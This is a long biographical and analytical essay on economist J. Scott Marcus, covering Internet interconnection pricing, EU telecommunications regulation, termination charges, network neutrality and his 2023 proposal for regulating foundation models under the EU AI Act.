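# J. Scott Marcus: a career from Internet engineering to European AI policy

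## From Internet backbone engineer to adviser at the US telecommunications regulator

J. Scott Marcus is an engineer, economist and public policy analyst who works on the regulation of electronic communications and, more recently, of artificial intelligence. He worked in the United States until 2005, first as Chief Technology Officer of one of the largest Internet companies of the 1990s, then as an adviser at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). That year he joined a German research institute, and he has worked on European policy since.

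Three documents supply most of the dates: the profiles Bruegel's *J. Scott Marcus* and CEPS's *J. Scott Marcus*, and a curriculum vitae from a court filing that EFF (2006), the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, keeps online. The main posts are:

- March 1990 to July 2001: GTE Internetworking (Genuity from 2000), Chief Technology Officer. The company carried Internet traffic over long distances and hosted websites.
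- 2000 to 2002: American Registry for Internet Numbers (ARIN), board member. ARIN hands out blocks of Internet addresses to networks in North America.
- 2001 to 2005: FCC, Senior Advisor for Internet Technology. The FCC regulates telecommunications and broadcasting in the United States.
- 2005 to 2015: WIK-Consult, director. This is the consulting arm of WIK, a German institute for the economics of regulated networks.
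- To about 2024: Bruegel, Senior Fellow. Bruegel is an economics think tank in Brussels.
- Current: Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), Associate Senior Research Fellow. CEPS is a Brussels think tank on EU policy.
- Current: European University Institute, part-time professor. The institute, in Florence, does research and trains doctoral students in the social sciences. (The European University Institute itself gives the rank as part-time assistant professor.)

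Marcus's first degree was a B.A. in political science, with a specialisation in public administration, from the City College of New York. He then took a master's degree in engineering at Columbia University. The FCC press release *J. Scott Marcus Named Senior Advisor for Internet Technology* (2001) and an old biography on CircleID, a website about Internet infrastructure, list the master's as an M.A., while Bruegel and CEPS list it as an M.S. All four give the subject as engineering.

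### GTE Internetworking and the two Genuitys

The telephone company GTE set up GTE Internetworking in 1997 by combining its own Internet service for homes and small firms with BBN, a company it had just bought. BBN had developed the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, 28 years earlier, as GTE noted in its launch announcement. Marcus's curriculum vitae lists him under the single title of Chief Technology Officer of GTE Internetworking from 1990, but the unit did not exist before 1997, so the earlier years were presumably at BBN or another predecessor. His Internet Governance Forum entry, *MARCUS J Scott (Mr), WIK, Germany*, supports that reading because it adds "and related firms" after the company's name.

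In his curriculum vitae, Marcus lists regulatory and public policy advocacy first among his duties as chief technology officer. He also handled publicity on technology, oversaw the company's part in standards bodies and set its research agenda, including the work that GTE's laboratories did for it. He directly managed only the technical functions that needed a senior executive's backing, of which he names two, network security and the policy on interconnection with other networks. His work on interconnection led to his best-known work in economics.

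Fusco (2000), in *GTE Internetworking Gets Corporate Makeover*, reported that the business had sales of $1 billion in 1999, up 79 percent in a year, and 5,000 large business customers. Its traffic ran over a 17,000-mile fibre network, which GTE had built with a ring layout to lower the risk of outages.

In April 2000 GTE renamed its Internet backbone unit Genuity and prepared to sell most of it to the public. GTE wanted the FCC to approve its $53 billion merger with Bell Atlantic, which created Verizon. Federal law barred local telephone companies like Bell Atlantic from selling long-distance voice or data services in their home regions, so GTE had to give up the backbone. It kept a right to buy back up to 80 percent within five years.

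The name Genuity came from a different company, a web-hosting firm that GTE Internetworking agreed to buy in 1997 from Bechtel Enterprises, an arm of the construction group, according to GTE's announcement at the time. That firm's technology chief was Rodney Joffe. According to the biographical page *Rodney Lance Joffe (born 1954)*, he then became chief technology officer of one division of GTE Internetworking, so for a while the group had more than one person with that title.

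Marcus also wrote a textbook in these years, *Designing Wide Area Networks and Internetworks: A Practical Guide*, which Addison-Wesley published. In May 1999, before the book was published, three economists in Toulouse cited its fourteenth chapter as a source on what the US government still did for the Internet after privatising it.

### Peering, and a merger case

Those economists were writing about Internet backbones, the large long-distance networks that carry traffic between smaller networks and to other backbones. In *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet*, Crémer, Rey and Tirole (1999) put the number of Internet service providers at 7,000 and the number of backbones at 5 to 50, depending on the definition. GTE's backbone was one of the five big ones.

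Backbones exchange traffic for each other's customers under peering agreements, usually without payment. Peering also covers those customers' own customers, but it gives no right to send traffic onward to a third network. A network that wants to do so must buy a service called transit. When peers do not pay each other, each gets its revenue from its own customers, an arrangement economists call "bill-and-keep".

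Choosing which networks to accept as peers was an engineering decision with financial consequences. Crémer and colleagues give the example of one backbone with most of its customers in San Francisco and another with customers in both San Francisco and Boston. Each hands traffic over at the nearest junction. If the two networks meet only near San Francisco, the first hands over its Boston-bound messages there, and the second has to carry them across the continent. The second also has to carry the replies back because there is no junction near Boston. Backbones therefore insisted that peers have several junctions in suitable places, a national high-speed network and an operations centre open around the clock.

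The Toulouse group came to the subject through a competition case. In 1998 the US Department of Justice and the European Commission investigated the merger of WorldCom and MCI, each of which owned one of the four largest backbones. Crémer, Rey and Tirole advised GTE on the case, and in their paper they thank Marcus, among others, for discussions of the technology and economics of the Internet. In their model, the larger of two backbones prefers a worse connection than the smaller one does. Its customers can already reach most people on their own network, so they lose less from a bad link, and the rival becomes less attractive to new customers. A dominant backbone might gain most by degrading its links to small rivals one at a time. The argument suited GTE, a plausible victim of this strategy, and the economists disclosed that they had advised it. The authorities approved the merger only after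 the companies agreed to divest about half of their Internet assets.

According to the 1999 paper, free exchange between peers was probably a leftover from the days of government funding and might not last. The paper left open what would change if backbones started to charge for it.

### What it costs to win a customer

Marcus took up that question with the Toulouse economists Jean-Jacques Laffont, Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Tirole presented their paper, *Internet Interconnection and the Off-Net-Cost Pricing Principle*, at a conference in Toulouse in January 2001, while Marcus was still at Genuity (Tirole, 2001). A five-page version, *Internet Peering*, followed the same year (Laffont, Marcus and colleagues, 2001), and the *RAND Journal of Economics* published the full article under the original title two years later (Laffont, Marcus and colleagues,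 2003).

The central quantity is the termination charge, which one network pays another for delivering traffic to the second network's customer. In the basic model, websites send traffic and consumers receive it. Each unit of traffic costs c_o to send and c_t to deliver. When the website and the consumer use the same backbone, the traffic is "on-net" and that backbone bears both costs. When they use different backbones, the traffic is "off-net". The website's backbone then bears c_o and pays the termination charge, a, to the consumer's backbone, which bears c_t.

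The paper's main result is that the termination charge affects all prices equally, even though backbones pay it only on off-net traffic. Competing backbones charge every customer as if all of that customer's traffic were off-net.

The reason lies in what a backbone gives up when it wins a customer from a rival. Let both costs be 2 and the termination charge 1, and suppose that a backbone wins a consumer. Traffic to this consumer from the backbone's own websites used to cost it 3, that is, 2 for sending plus 1 in termination charge. Now it carries the traffic all the way, for 4, so its costs rise by 1. Traffic from the rival's websites used to cost it nothing. Now it must deliver that traffic for 2 and collects 1, and its costs again rise by 1. It makes no difference where the traffic comes from. The same holds for a website:

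| Customer won from the rival | Other end of the traffic | Cost before | Cost after | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Own website | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 |
| Consumer | Rival's website | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Website | Own consumer | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 |
| Website | Rival's consumer | 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |

Per unit of traffic, a consumer adds c_t − a to a backbone's costs and a website adds c_o + a, where c_t is the cost of delivering the traffic, c_o is the cost of sending it, and a is the charge the sending backbone pays the delivering one. If the backbones are close enough substitutes to compete prices down to cost, they charge these amounts. Suppose c_t and c_o are both 2. With a = 0, which is ordinary peering, each side pays 2. With a = 1, the consumer pays 1 and the website pays 3. With a = 2, the charge covers the whole cost of delivery, and the website pays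 all 4. If a is above 2, the consumer's price is negative, so the backbone pays people to receive traffic. The total is always 4 because the charge cancels out when the two prices are added.

Patrick DeGraba, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, makes the same argument from the perspective of the network that might lose the customer. In *Reconciling the Off-Net Cost Pricing Principle with Efficient Network Utilization*, he assumes that all costs are zero, the termination charge is a penny a minute, and one network has every customer. A new network would pay up to a penny a minute to attract someone who only receives calls, since it would collect that charge from the old network. The old network would pay just as much to keep that customer, since it would otherwise owe the charge to the new network. The customer therefore receives the penny a minute even on calls that stay within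 the old network.

This differed from earlier models of telephone interconnection, in which only the caller paid. Lecture slides by Tirole (2006), *Interconnection Among Competitors and the Regulation of Telecommunications*, explain the concern in those models. If half of all calls go to the other network, a charge above the cost of delivery raises each operator's average cost per call. Two rivals can therefore push up retail prices by agreeing on a high charge, even if the payments between them cancel out. For example, if originating and delivering a call each cost 2 and the charge is 4, a call appears to cost 5 on average instead of 4. When receivers also pay, a higher charge shifts costs from the receiver to the sender, so it determines how they split the cost of the call.

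### Who should pay, and when the rule fails

How the cost of traffic is split between websites and visitors still matters, because a website often cannot pass its share on to visitors. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) describes a site that pays more for outgoing traffic and would have to recover tiny sums from thousands or millions of visitors. Setting up the payments may cost more than they bring in, and a site short of cash may post less. The termination charge then changes the amount of traffic. A site that sells something or takes small payments can add the extra cost to its price, while the visitor saves the same amount on the connection. Laffont and colleagues found that in a range of such cases the charge has no effect.

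Tirole's slides also give a formula for the best charge, from a related model of telephone calls. If a call is worth β times as much to the receiver as to the caller, the two should split the cost in that proportion, which requires a = c_t − βc/(1 + β), where c is the full cost of the call and c_t is the cost of delivering it. With c = 4 and c_t = 2, equal benefits give a charge of zero, so free peering is best. If the receiver gets a third of the caller's benefit, the best charge is 1 and the prices are 3 and 1. In 1996 the FCC had adopted a charge equal to the cost of delivery for telephone networks, but in this model that charge is right only if the receiver gets no benefit from the call. When the benefits vary unpredictably from call to call, the two prices should add up to less than the cost, but no termination charge can achieve this because the sum of the prices does not depend on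 the charge.

The pricing rule rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that backbones compete hard on price and offer nearly the same service. The basic model also assumes that customers do not send or receive less when the price goes up, and that each customer only sends or only receives. Laffont and colleagues relaxed several of these assumptions and called the result "remarkably robust", saying that it still holds with mixed traffic and variable demand, among other extensions.

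DeGraba disagreed on those two points. Suppose that everybody makes and receives about as many calls, that people talk less when calls cost more, and that carrying calls costs nothing. Under the rule, callers pay *a* per minute even on-net, so they hang up too early. The rule cannot hold in such a market, because a network can profit by departing from it. The network charges a tiny fee for on-net calls, passes half of it to the receiver, keeps the other half and trims its off-net prices slightly. Its customers talk for longer and are better off, so everyone joins, and it earns a profit, whereas it earned none under the rule.

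A network can also undermine the efficient prices if some customers only receive calls. It can sign up only those customers, deter on-net callers with a prohibitive price, and earn its revenue from the termination charges that its rivals owe it. DeGraba concludes that the pursuit of termination payments competes with the gain from letting customers talk as much as they want, and outweighs it when traffic is lopsided. His result matches the rule when the charge already splits the cost in proportion to the benefits. His formula for that charge is the same as Tirole's, written in different notation.

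This criticism seems to me less damaging for the web of 2001 than for telephones. Websites mostly sent traffic and consumers mostly received it, which is the lopsided case. To depart from the others' pricing, a backbone would also have to charge different prices for on-net and off-net traffic, but backbones charged largely by the capacity of a customer's link, whatever the destination.

The assumption that the backbones have equal standing is weaker. In *Transit versus (Paid) Peering*, Jahn and Prüfer (2005) let networks differ in size and choose between free peering, paid peering and transit through a third network. In their model, networks of similar size peer and the others use transit. The termination charge that Laffont and colleagues took as given is part of an earlier decision about whether to connect directly.

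### The FCC

Marcus left Genuity in July 2001, and on 31 August the FCC announced his appointment as Senior Advisor for Internet Technology. Its chairman, Michael Powell, expected him to provide technical expertise and leadership "as we assess the Internet's impact on the communications industry". The announcement listed the economics and public policy of backbone interconnection first among his research interests.

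CEPS describes Marcus as an adviser to the FCC chairman, and Bruegel describes him as a peer of the agency's Chief Economist and Chief Technologist. The descriptions are compatible, since one concerns whom he advised and the other his level. The 2001 announcement includes neither description, and the FCC's record, *J. Scott Marcus Named Senior Advisor for Internet Technology*, lists the post under the office for plans and policy.

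When Marcus joined the FCC, it regulated telephone interconnection in detail but did not regulate Internet backbones. *The Digital Handshake*, an FCC working paper, had argued for this approach on the grounds that backbones competed with one another and that competition law could deal with any that became dominant, as it had with WorldCom and MCI. The pricing model fits this position fairly well as long as competition is strong, because backbones then gain nothing from a high termination charge. It fits less well in a market with one dominant backbone, the situation GTE had feared in 1998.

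The full article came out in 2003, midway through Marcus's time at the FCC. By then he was also looking at how other governments handled the same problems. He wrote an FCC paper on the European Union's new telecommunications rules, and in 2004 the agency lent him to the European Commission.

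## Telecommunications studies in Europe

The FCC published Marcus's *The Potential Relevance to the United States of the European Union's ... Regulatory Framework for Telecommunications* in July 2002 as number 36 in its working paper series. Marcus (2002) assessed the strengths and weaknesses of the framework, which the EU had adopted that March, and considered what American regulators could take from it.

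American law defined "telecommunications services" and "information services" separately and applied different rules to each. In *The Emerging EU Regulatory Framework*, presented at a conference in Colorado, Marcus (2003) explained why this was becoming awkward. Telephone calls had once run only over telephone networks and cable programmes only over cable, but by then cable companies sold telephone service and calls also ran over the Internet. As a result, two services that looked alike to a customer could fall under different rules. The EU tried to avoid the problem by replacing technical definitions with economic tests.

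### How the EU framework works

A regulator starts by defining a market. It asks whether a single company controlling the whole supply of a service could profitably raise its price by 5 to 10 percent permanently. If customers would switch to an alternative, that alternative belongs in the market too. In *Europe's New Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications in Action*, Marcus quotes an example from the Commission's guidelines. Cable and satellite connections may share a market because people use both to reach the Internet. Pagers and mobile phones may belong to separate markets because customers see them as different products, even though both can deliver short messages.

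The regulator then checks whether any firm in the market has significant market power (SMP), meaning it can act largely without regard to competitors and customers. Several firms can also hold SMP jointly. Regulators use market share as a rough guide. They seldom find SMP below 40 percent and presume it above 50 percent.

The regulator imposes obligations from a fixed list on a firm with significant market power (SMP). The firm may have to publish its terms, treat all buyers alike, keep separate accounts, open its network to rivals or accept price controls. The regulator need not show that the firm has abused its position. If no firm has SMP, the regulator must withdraw any such obligations already in force. This approach is called asymmetric regulation because competitors in the same market have different duties depending on their strength.

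In 2003 Marcus expected the European framework to lead to much the same conclusions as American regulation, through a simpler and more flexible process. He added that nobody could know how well it worked until the member states had applied it.

Two years later, Marcus withdrew the forecast in *Is the U.S. Dancing to a Different Drummer?* He wrote that the European system was working roughly as he had hoped, but that the FCC had changed course. It had deregulated wired networks, above all for broadband, although some of their owners probably still had market power. He complained that none of the rulings contained "any economic analysis worthy of the name". He expected most American households to end up with a choice between a telephone company and a cable company. He conceded that the effects on consumers so far were mixed, and that the United States might still do very well if the telephone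 companies built fibre widely and competed with cable.

The forecast was based on the record of American regulators, who for forty years had imposed obligations on firms they presumed to be powerful, but who were free to stop. A European regulator that finds significant market power (SMP), however, must impose at least one obligation.

### Five months at the Commission

From February to June 2004, Marcus worked in the European Commission's Information Society department in a role roughly equivalent to that of a part-time senior official. The German Marshall Fund of the United States, a foundation for transatlantic cooperation, paid for the stay with a grant. He worked on Internet telephony and contributed to the Commission's public consultation on it, according to his CircleID profile.

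Internet telephony was a good test of the framework because the drafters had not planned for it. Marcus judged that the economic part could be applied to it easily. If a telephone company with significant market power (SMP) moves its calls to Internet technology and customers notice no difference, it keeps its SMP status and its obligations. If the service is new, the regulator asks whether customers treat it as a substitute for the old one.

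Other parts of the law still depended on definitions that fitted Internet telephony badly. The rules on telephone service were based on the assumption that the network sets up the call, so they made the network operator responsible for tasks such as telling the emergency services where a caller is. With Internet telephony, one firm may set up the call, another may carry the conversation, and several more may transmit the data without being able to tell that it belongs to a telephone call.

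Marcus also read the directives as an engineer, treating them as a state machine, a program that moves from one defined condition to another when certain events occur. The law gave companies a clear procedure for becoming a "provider" but none for ceasing to be one. He wanted to know what would happen to a failed company's telephone numbers, radio frequencies and subscribers.

Workload was also an issue. The Commission had listed 18 markets, and the EU had just grown to 25 member states. For each market, each national regulator could have to send the Commission separate notices on the market's definition, on significant market power (SMP) and on obligations, for a total of up to 1,350 notices. The Commission could order a regulator to withdraw a market definition or an SMP finding, as it had already done with Finland over international calls, but it could only comment on obligations.

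His overall verdict was favourable, but he gave it early. By mid-June 2004, only the United Kingdom and Finland had made much progress with the analysis. Eight of the fifteen older member states and all ten new ones had not submitted any notifications.

### The 2008 study of interconnection

In 2005 Marcus moved to WIK-Consult. His *Framework for Interconnection of IP-Based Networks* (2006), written for the German regulator, compared the American and British rules on what networks pay one another. He then wrote a larger WIK study for the European Commission, *The Future of IP Interconnection* (2008), with his colleagues Dieter Elixmann and Kenneth Carter. Patrick Rey, his co-author on the pricing of Internet traffic, was one of the study's outside experts.

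Telephone companies were replacing their old equipment with networks based on the Internet Protocol, the common format for Internet data, which would bring together two very different payment systems. Regulators controlled what telephone companies paid each other, while Internet network operators negotiated their own peering and transit agreements. The Commission asked for a comparison of the two systems in Europe and elsewhere, an analysis of how they were likely to develop and advice on regulation.

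In European telephony, the caller's network paid a termination charge to the recipient's network. In WIK's newsletter, Marcus explained why competition does not keep this charge low. The recipient's network bills a competitor, whose customers cannot choose the network of the person they call. A high charge also tends to set a minimum for the competitor's retail prices. European regulators capped the charges, but Marcus and his co-authors thought they were still several times too high.

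The mobile termination charge averaged 8.55 cents a minute in 2008, against 0.57 to 1.13 cents for fixed lines, according to the European Commission press release *Telecoms* (2009). Among member states it ranged from 2 cents in Cyprus to 15 in Bulgaria. The blog post *Terminate terminating fees* (2008) calculates the resulting price floor by multiplying the charge by the share of customers on other networks. At the average charge, a mobile operator with 30 percent of the market would pay about 6 cents for every minute its customers spend calling other mobiles, before its own costs.

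At a workshop that November, Marcus (2008), in *The Termination Conundrum as Networks Migrate to IP-based NGNs*, used figures from 13 countries to argue that high prices discouraged calls. The line he fitted to them falls from about 510 minutes a month at 5 US cents a minute to about 160 minutes at 20 cents. I would not put much weight on the slope, because the "price" is an operator's revenue divided by minutes of use, so a flat-rate customer who talks more automatically appears to pay less per minute. Marcus noted that the data left out some calls, perhaps a fifth, in countries where the caller's network pays.

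He did not expect new technology to solve the problem. Voice would soon account for only a small part of a network's costs, and firms like Skype could sell calls without owning a network, so the old reasons for the charge were weakening. But mobile operators got 15 to 20 percent or more of their revenue from it, so they had a strong incentive to keep it.

The study recommended a "fast glide", in which mobile charges would fall over three to five years to a fixed target, much lower than charges at the time but not necessarily zero. The gradual fall would give operators time to adjust, since lower charges would probably mean higher monthly fees and smaller handset subsidies. Marcus and his co-authors left retail prices to the market and advised against copying the complicated American system.

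They recommended almost no change for Internet data. They saw no need to require networks to peer, but thought regulators should be able to intervene if interconnection broke down, especially if market power was the cause.

The Commission was already moving in the same direction on mobile charges. In June 2008 it had proposed that regulators count only the costs that voice calls themselves cause, which Marcus expected to lower the charge to 2 or 3 cents. Charges fell much further, though more slowly than the study had recommended. Since January 2024 the EU-wide maximum for mobile calls has been 0.2 cents a minute, less than a fortieth of the 2008 average and below what fixed networks charged in 2008.

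### Network neutrality

The 2008 study also covered network neutrality, the principle that Internet providers should not block, slow or favour particular traffic without good technical reason. It recommended no major new rules, but said that providers should disclose any blocking or degrading of services and that regulators might set a minimum quality. Existing telecommunications and competition law, it argued, would probably deal with other problems. *Terminate terminating fees*, which praised the study, disagreed on this point because only telecommunications companies could appeal to a regulator at the time. A website had no such recourse if a provider blocked its traffic.

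The European Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection commissioned a full study of the subject. *Network Neutrality* (Marcus, Nooren and colleagues) covered the technology, economics, effects on business models and government responses in the EU and the United States. WIK led the work, which also involved Pieter Nooren of the Dutch research organisation TNO, Jonathan Cave of RAND Europe and, again, Carter. Marcus and colleagues (2011) presented the results to the committee on 26 May 2011.

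The transatlantic comparison mattered because Europe and the United States had regulated access so differently, a connection made in another article in the March 2008 issue of WIK's newsletter. In Germany the former monopoly had to rent its lines to rivals, so customers could leave a provider that blocked popular services. On this view, the rules on significant market power (SMP) already provide much of the protection that a neutrality law would, while the American duopoly that Marcus had criticised does not. The argument depends on customers being able to tell when their provider is slowing a service down, which is often hard.

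The same committee asked for an update while the EU was negotiating a neutrality law, on which Parliament had adopted its first position in April 2014. Marcus is the only named contributor to the 112-page study, *Network neutrality revisited* (Marcus, 2014), which came out that December. It drew on replies to a public consultation that the Commission had held in 2012 and 2013. The Commission had made little use of the replies and never published a full analysis of them. Marcus (2015) told a meeting of network engineers in Amsterdam that he had gone through the 131 public written responses from organisations, and that the Commission had helped to tabulate more than 400 multiple-choice responses from citizens.

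Operators liked the result. In *Net Neutrality violations in Europe are “speculative and overblown”*, Christoph Steck presented the study as proof that most fears were unfounded. Steck was director of public policy at Telefónica, a large Spanish operator with an interest in light regulation. Consultation responses are better evidence of what interested parties think than of how often providers interfere with traffic.

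### Who should pay for the network

Marcus's academic work in Europe has centred on the European University Institute. He first served on the scientific committee for communications and media at the institute's Florence School of Regulation. He is now a part-time professor at its Centre for a Digital Society, according to the centre's *Scott Marcus*. The centre's reading list *Reshuffling the connectivity ecosystem* includes two of his works on paying for networks. One is *Network operators and content providers: Who bears the cost?*, written with A. Monti in 2011. The other, written with A. García-Herrero and L. Guetta-Jeanrenaud in 2022, is on promoting fast broadband after the pandemic.

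The question in the 2011 title came back in February 2022, when four large European operators published an open letter asking the Commission for a law that would make big content firms, such as video streaming services, help pay for the networks. Open Future's *The limits of the fair share debate* (2023) traces the idea to a dispute ten years earlier over "sending party network pays", which would extend the telephone system's termination charge to Internet traffic. The Commission consulted on this and other matters from 23 February to 19 May 2023, according to its *Summary Report on the results of the exploratory consultation* (2023).

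Bruegel held a discussion on the proposal on 3 May, during the consultation. According to Bruegel's *Compensation between Content and Application Providers (CAPs) and network operators*, Marcus chaired it, and the speakers were Ilsa Godlovitch of WIK-Consult and Johan Keetelaar of the economics consultancy Oxera. In 2008, Marcus had published an argument directly relevant to the demand, that negotiated prices for peering, often zero, were reasonable market outcomes that needed no regulator. He had also quoted the equipment maker Cisco as saying that streaming video was not overwhelming the Internet.

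ETNO and GSMA (2024), the trade associations of European telecommunications operators and of the mobile industry, reply that content firms are not peers. They argue that free exchange of traffic developed between operators who each brought customers to the other. They say content firms pay for long-distance transport and interconnection but not for the more expensive access networks that reach people's homes. They add that the largest content firms are gaining bargaining power along the whole chain.

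The operators' argument for a fee has some merit. Marcus's 2008 slides use an FCC advisory group's definition of peering, which describes free peering as barter between parties who see a roughly equal exchange of value. If the exchange is unequal, however, the usual remedy is to negotiate a price, and the operators want a law. Their subscribers also pay them for a connection, largely to receive online content. If providers compete hard, the pricing model that Marcus developed with the Toulouse economists implies that they would pass the fee on to subscribers as lower prices, leaving little extra for construction. The fee would help fund networks mainly where competition is weak, and in those markets the EU framework limits what operators may charge.

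The Elcano Royal Institute's *A connectivity package for the EU* lists the big operators and southern member states as supporters of the proposal, and other operators, the large technology firms and northern member states as opponents. In a later Commission consultation, 67 percent of respondents opposed intervention in interconnection, according to *Consultation on EU's Future Connectivity Networks*, a post on Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog. In January 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act, its planned overhaul of telecommunications law, without a compulsory fee. Parliament and the member states must agree to the Act before it can become law.

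## The Bruegel fellowship and the 2023 proposal for the AI Act

Marcus left WIK-Consult in August 2015 and moved to Bruegel. Bruegel's *2015 Annual Report* (2015) lists him as a visiting scholar, and its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists him as a senior fellow, so the fellowship probably began in 2016. Bruegel now describes the post in the past tense but does not say when he left. The latest work on its page about him is from 23 September 2024. An undated European University Institute profile lists both his Bruegel and CEPS posts as current, so they seem to have overlapped.

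Bruegel asks its scholars to complete an *Annual Disclosure of Outside Interests*, and Marcus signed one for each year from 2019 to 2023. Work counts as "paid" up to €5,000 and "significantly paid" above that. Most of his clients were public bodies, which hired him directly or through a consultancy. He worked on broadband, mobile roaming and network neutrality for the European Commission, on broadband and Brazilian media for the OECD, and on telecommunications questions for the regulators of Bahrain, Thailand and Germany. He was also an unpaid expert witness for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Jewel v. NSA*, a lawsuit over US government surveillance.

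For 2023, the year of his AI Act paper, Marcus declared a network neutrality study for the Commission, a study for the European Parliament on sharing customers' financial data, and a paid interview. He named no AI developer as a client in any of the five declarations. However, the Commission had drafted the AI Act, so he was criticising the work of an institution that paid for some of his other studies.

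The declarations cover a scholar's own interests but not Bruegel's income. In 2015 Bruegel's members were 18 EU governments, 30 corporations and 11 institutions. Members help choose the research questions, but scholars publish under their own names and Bruegel takes no position.

### From the digital single market to AI at work

Marcus continued to write about telecommunications at Bruegel. *New network neutrality rules in Europe* (2016) compared the law that the EU adopted in November 2015 with the American rules, and predicted that the law would change little because problems were rare in Europe. His range of subjects also widened at Bruegel, and by 2022 he had written with colleagues about the pandemic's effect on trade within the EU and about high-tech sanctions against Russia.

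The Parliament committee that had commissioned his neutrality studies also wanted to know what the EU could gain from its digital single market, a project to make online trade between EU countries as easy as trade within one. Marcus, Petropoulos and Yeung (2019) estimated the potential gain in *Contribution to Growth* at €177 billion a year, or 1.2 percent of the EU's 2017 GDP, once the laws of the 2014–2019 term had taken full effect.

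They started from the Commission's impact assessments, the forecasts that accompany its proposals. They corrected figures that looked wrong, removed benefits that several assessments had counted, and added up the rest. Four laws supply almost nine-tenths of the total:

- the new telecommunications code, €81 billion
- rules on the re-use of public-sector data, €45 billion
- a single online gateway to government services, €20 billion
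- a ban on unjustified geo-blocking, by which online shops turn away customers from other EU countries, €10 billion

Marcus and his colleagues checked the €177 billion total against estimates of the gains from the single market as a whole, which one survey of the research put at 2 to 4 percent of GDP. Because that upper limit is so high, the comparison would reveal gross double counting but cannot confirm the total. They also warned that some assessments reported benefits but not costs, and that member states might have passed similar laws on their own. The total is therefore best read as the Commission's own expectations with the most visible errors removed.

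The study discussed AI mainly as a task for the next Parliament. Marcus and his co-authors rated public funding for AI and robotics as a measure with high gains and few obstacles. They also thought the EU would probably need new legislation on liability for harm involving AI.

Later that year Georgios Petropoulos, Marcus, Nicolas Moës and Enrico Bergamini examined the future of jobs in *Digitalisation and European welfare states* (2019), with funding from the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. They expected AI and automation to change work enormously, but not necessarily to cause mass unemployment. Robots and computers had not so far brought a marked rise in unemployment. They expected AI to reach further than robots, into every service industry, but to create jobs as well as destroy them.

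Petropoulos and colleagues were more worried about how to pay for the welfare state. Many EU countries finance benefits largely from contributions on wages. Workers' share of national income had been falling for two decades, and fewer workers had to support more pensioners. If governments raised employers' contributions, firms might replace workers with machines even faster. The researchers therefore thought countries would inevitably move towards benefits for all residents, funded from general taxation. This would also help people who find work through online platforms, who often count as self-employed and fall outside the existing schemes.

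Marcus returned to employers' motives in March 2023, when he reviewed a joint report by the Commission and the US Council of Economic Advisers. In Bruegel's *A high-level view of the impact of AI on the workforce*, he distinguished AI that makes workers more productive from AI that replaces them. Warehousing was the worrying case, because in five EU countries and the United States the value the industry produced had tended to grow faster than its workers' earnings. He agreed with the report's advice on training, stronger regulators and support for AI that benefits workers. But he thought firms' incentives would be critical, since companies may prefer cutting jobs to making workers more effective. He also thought it would take considerable work to put the advice on incentives into practice.

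### Why the draft Act fitted foundation models badly

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. Software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or helps to decide on loans is high-risk and must meet stricter requirements. Most other systems pose little or no risk.

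In *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by Bruegel on 19 July 2023, Marcus traced this structure to EU product liability law, which assumes that a product has one well-defined purpose. A foundation model has no single purpose. A firm can adapt the same model to write advertisements or to rank job applicants, and only the second use is high-risk. The developer cannot foresee every use, and training on vast amounts of unlabelled data can give the model abilities that nobody planned.

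Parliament had already proposed amendments placing duties on the provider of the model itself. A provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test the model for performance and safety, and document it for the firms that build on it. Marcus illustrated the first duty with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. More than 60 percent of websites are in English, so OpenAI knew before release that the training data favoured some languages over others. The company could look for the resulting errors and discrimination without knowing what customers would do with the model.

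Marcus welcomed these duties but thought them vague and potentially too burdensome. If every provider had to meet them in full, smaller firms would find it even harder to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### A full burden for systemic models only

He proposed reserving the full burden for what he called systemic foundation models. Their developers tend to be larger and can better afford to comply. They also have more customers, so their mistakes do more damage. He cited as a precedent the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes stricter duties on very large platforms and search engines. The telecommunications rules on significant market power (SMP) also burden some competitors more than others.

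Every other provider would still have to identify risks, test and document, because a small firm's model can end up in a high-risk product. The Commission would issue guidance on lighter testing and verification for these firms, but the checks would have to remain "not less than reasonably stringent". The Commission could also add models to the systemic list or remove them as the market changed.

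Regulators would need a way to recognise a systemic model, preferably before its release. Marcus suggested looking at the data, computing power and money that went into it. He presumed these would correlate with a model's later importance and with its developer's ability to pay for compliance, but offered no measurements. Regulators might also consider how far a provider let outsiders examine the model, for instance by publishing its code or showing it to vetted experts. Downloads, revenue and use in other companies' services would measure importance more directly, but are available only after release.

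He was less certain about outside audits. Models might pose risks great enough that external experts should examine them before and after release, but such experts were scarce. He suggested drawing on researchers and civil society, and requiring providers of systemic models to report incidents under a framework the OECD was developing.

He was firmer on security, and wanted the law to oblige these providers to invest heavily in it. He warned that protection against hackers would not stop someone from bribing an employee for access to a model. He also thought funding was still "rather low" for research on guardrails and on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, but he did not say how much firms should spend.

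### The adopted rules

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its rules on general-purpose AI models, the legal term for foundation models, have applied since August 2025. These rules are mainly in Articles 51 to 55, and Annex XIII lists criteria for deciding which models pose a "systemic risk".

| Subject | Marcus, July 2023 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of all providers | Risk identification, testing and documentation, with lighter checks for non-systemic models | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content (Article 53) |
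| Models with extra duties | Systemic foundation models, on an adjustable list | Models with systemic risk, on a list that the Commission publishes and updates (Articles 51 and 52) |
| Criteria before release | Data, computing power, investment | Data, computation or training cost, number of parameters, types of input and output, test results (Annex XIII) |
| Criteria after release | Downloads, revenue, use in other services | Business users and registered end users (Annex XIII) |
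| Openness | A possible criterion | No criterion, but open-source models without systemic risk escape most documentation duties |
| Copyright | A change to the Copyright Directive to settle permitted uses and royalties | No change to the Directive; providers must respect owners' opt-outs |
| Outside audit | Left open | Evaluation by the provider, with no compulsory outside audit (Article 55) |
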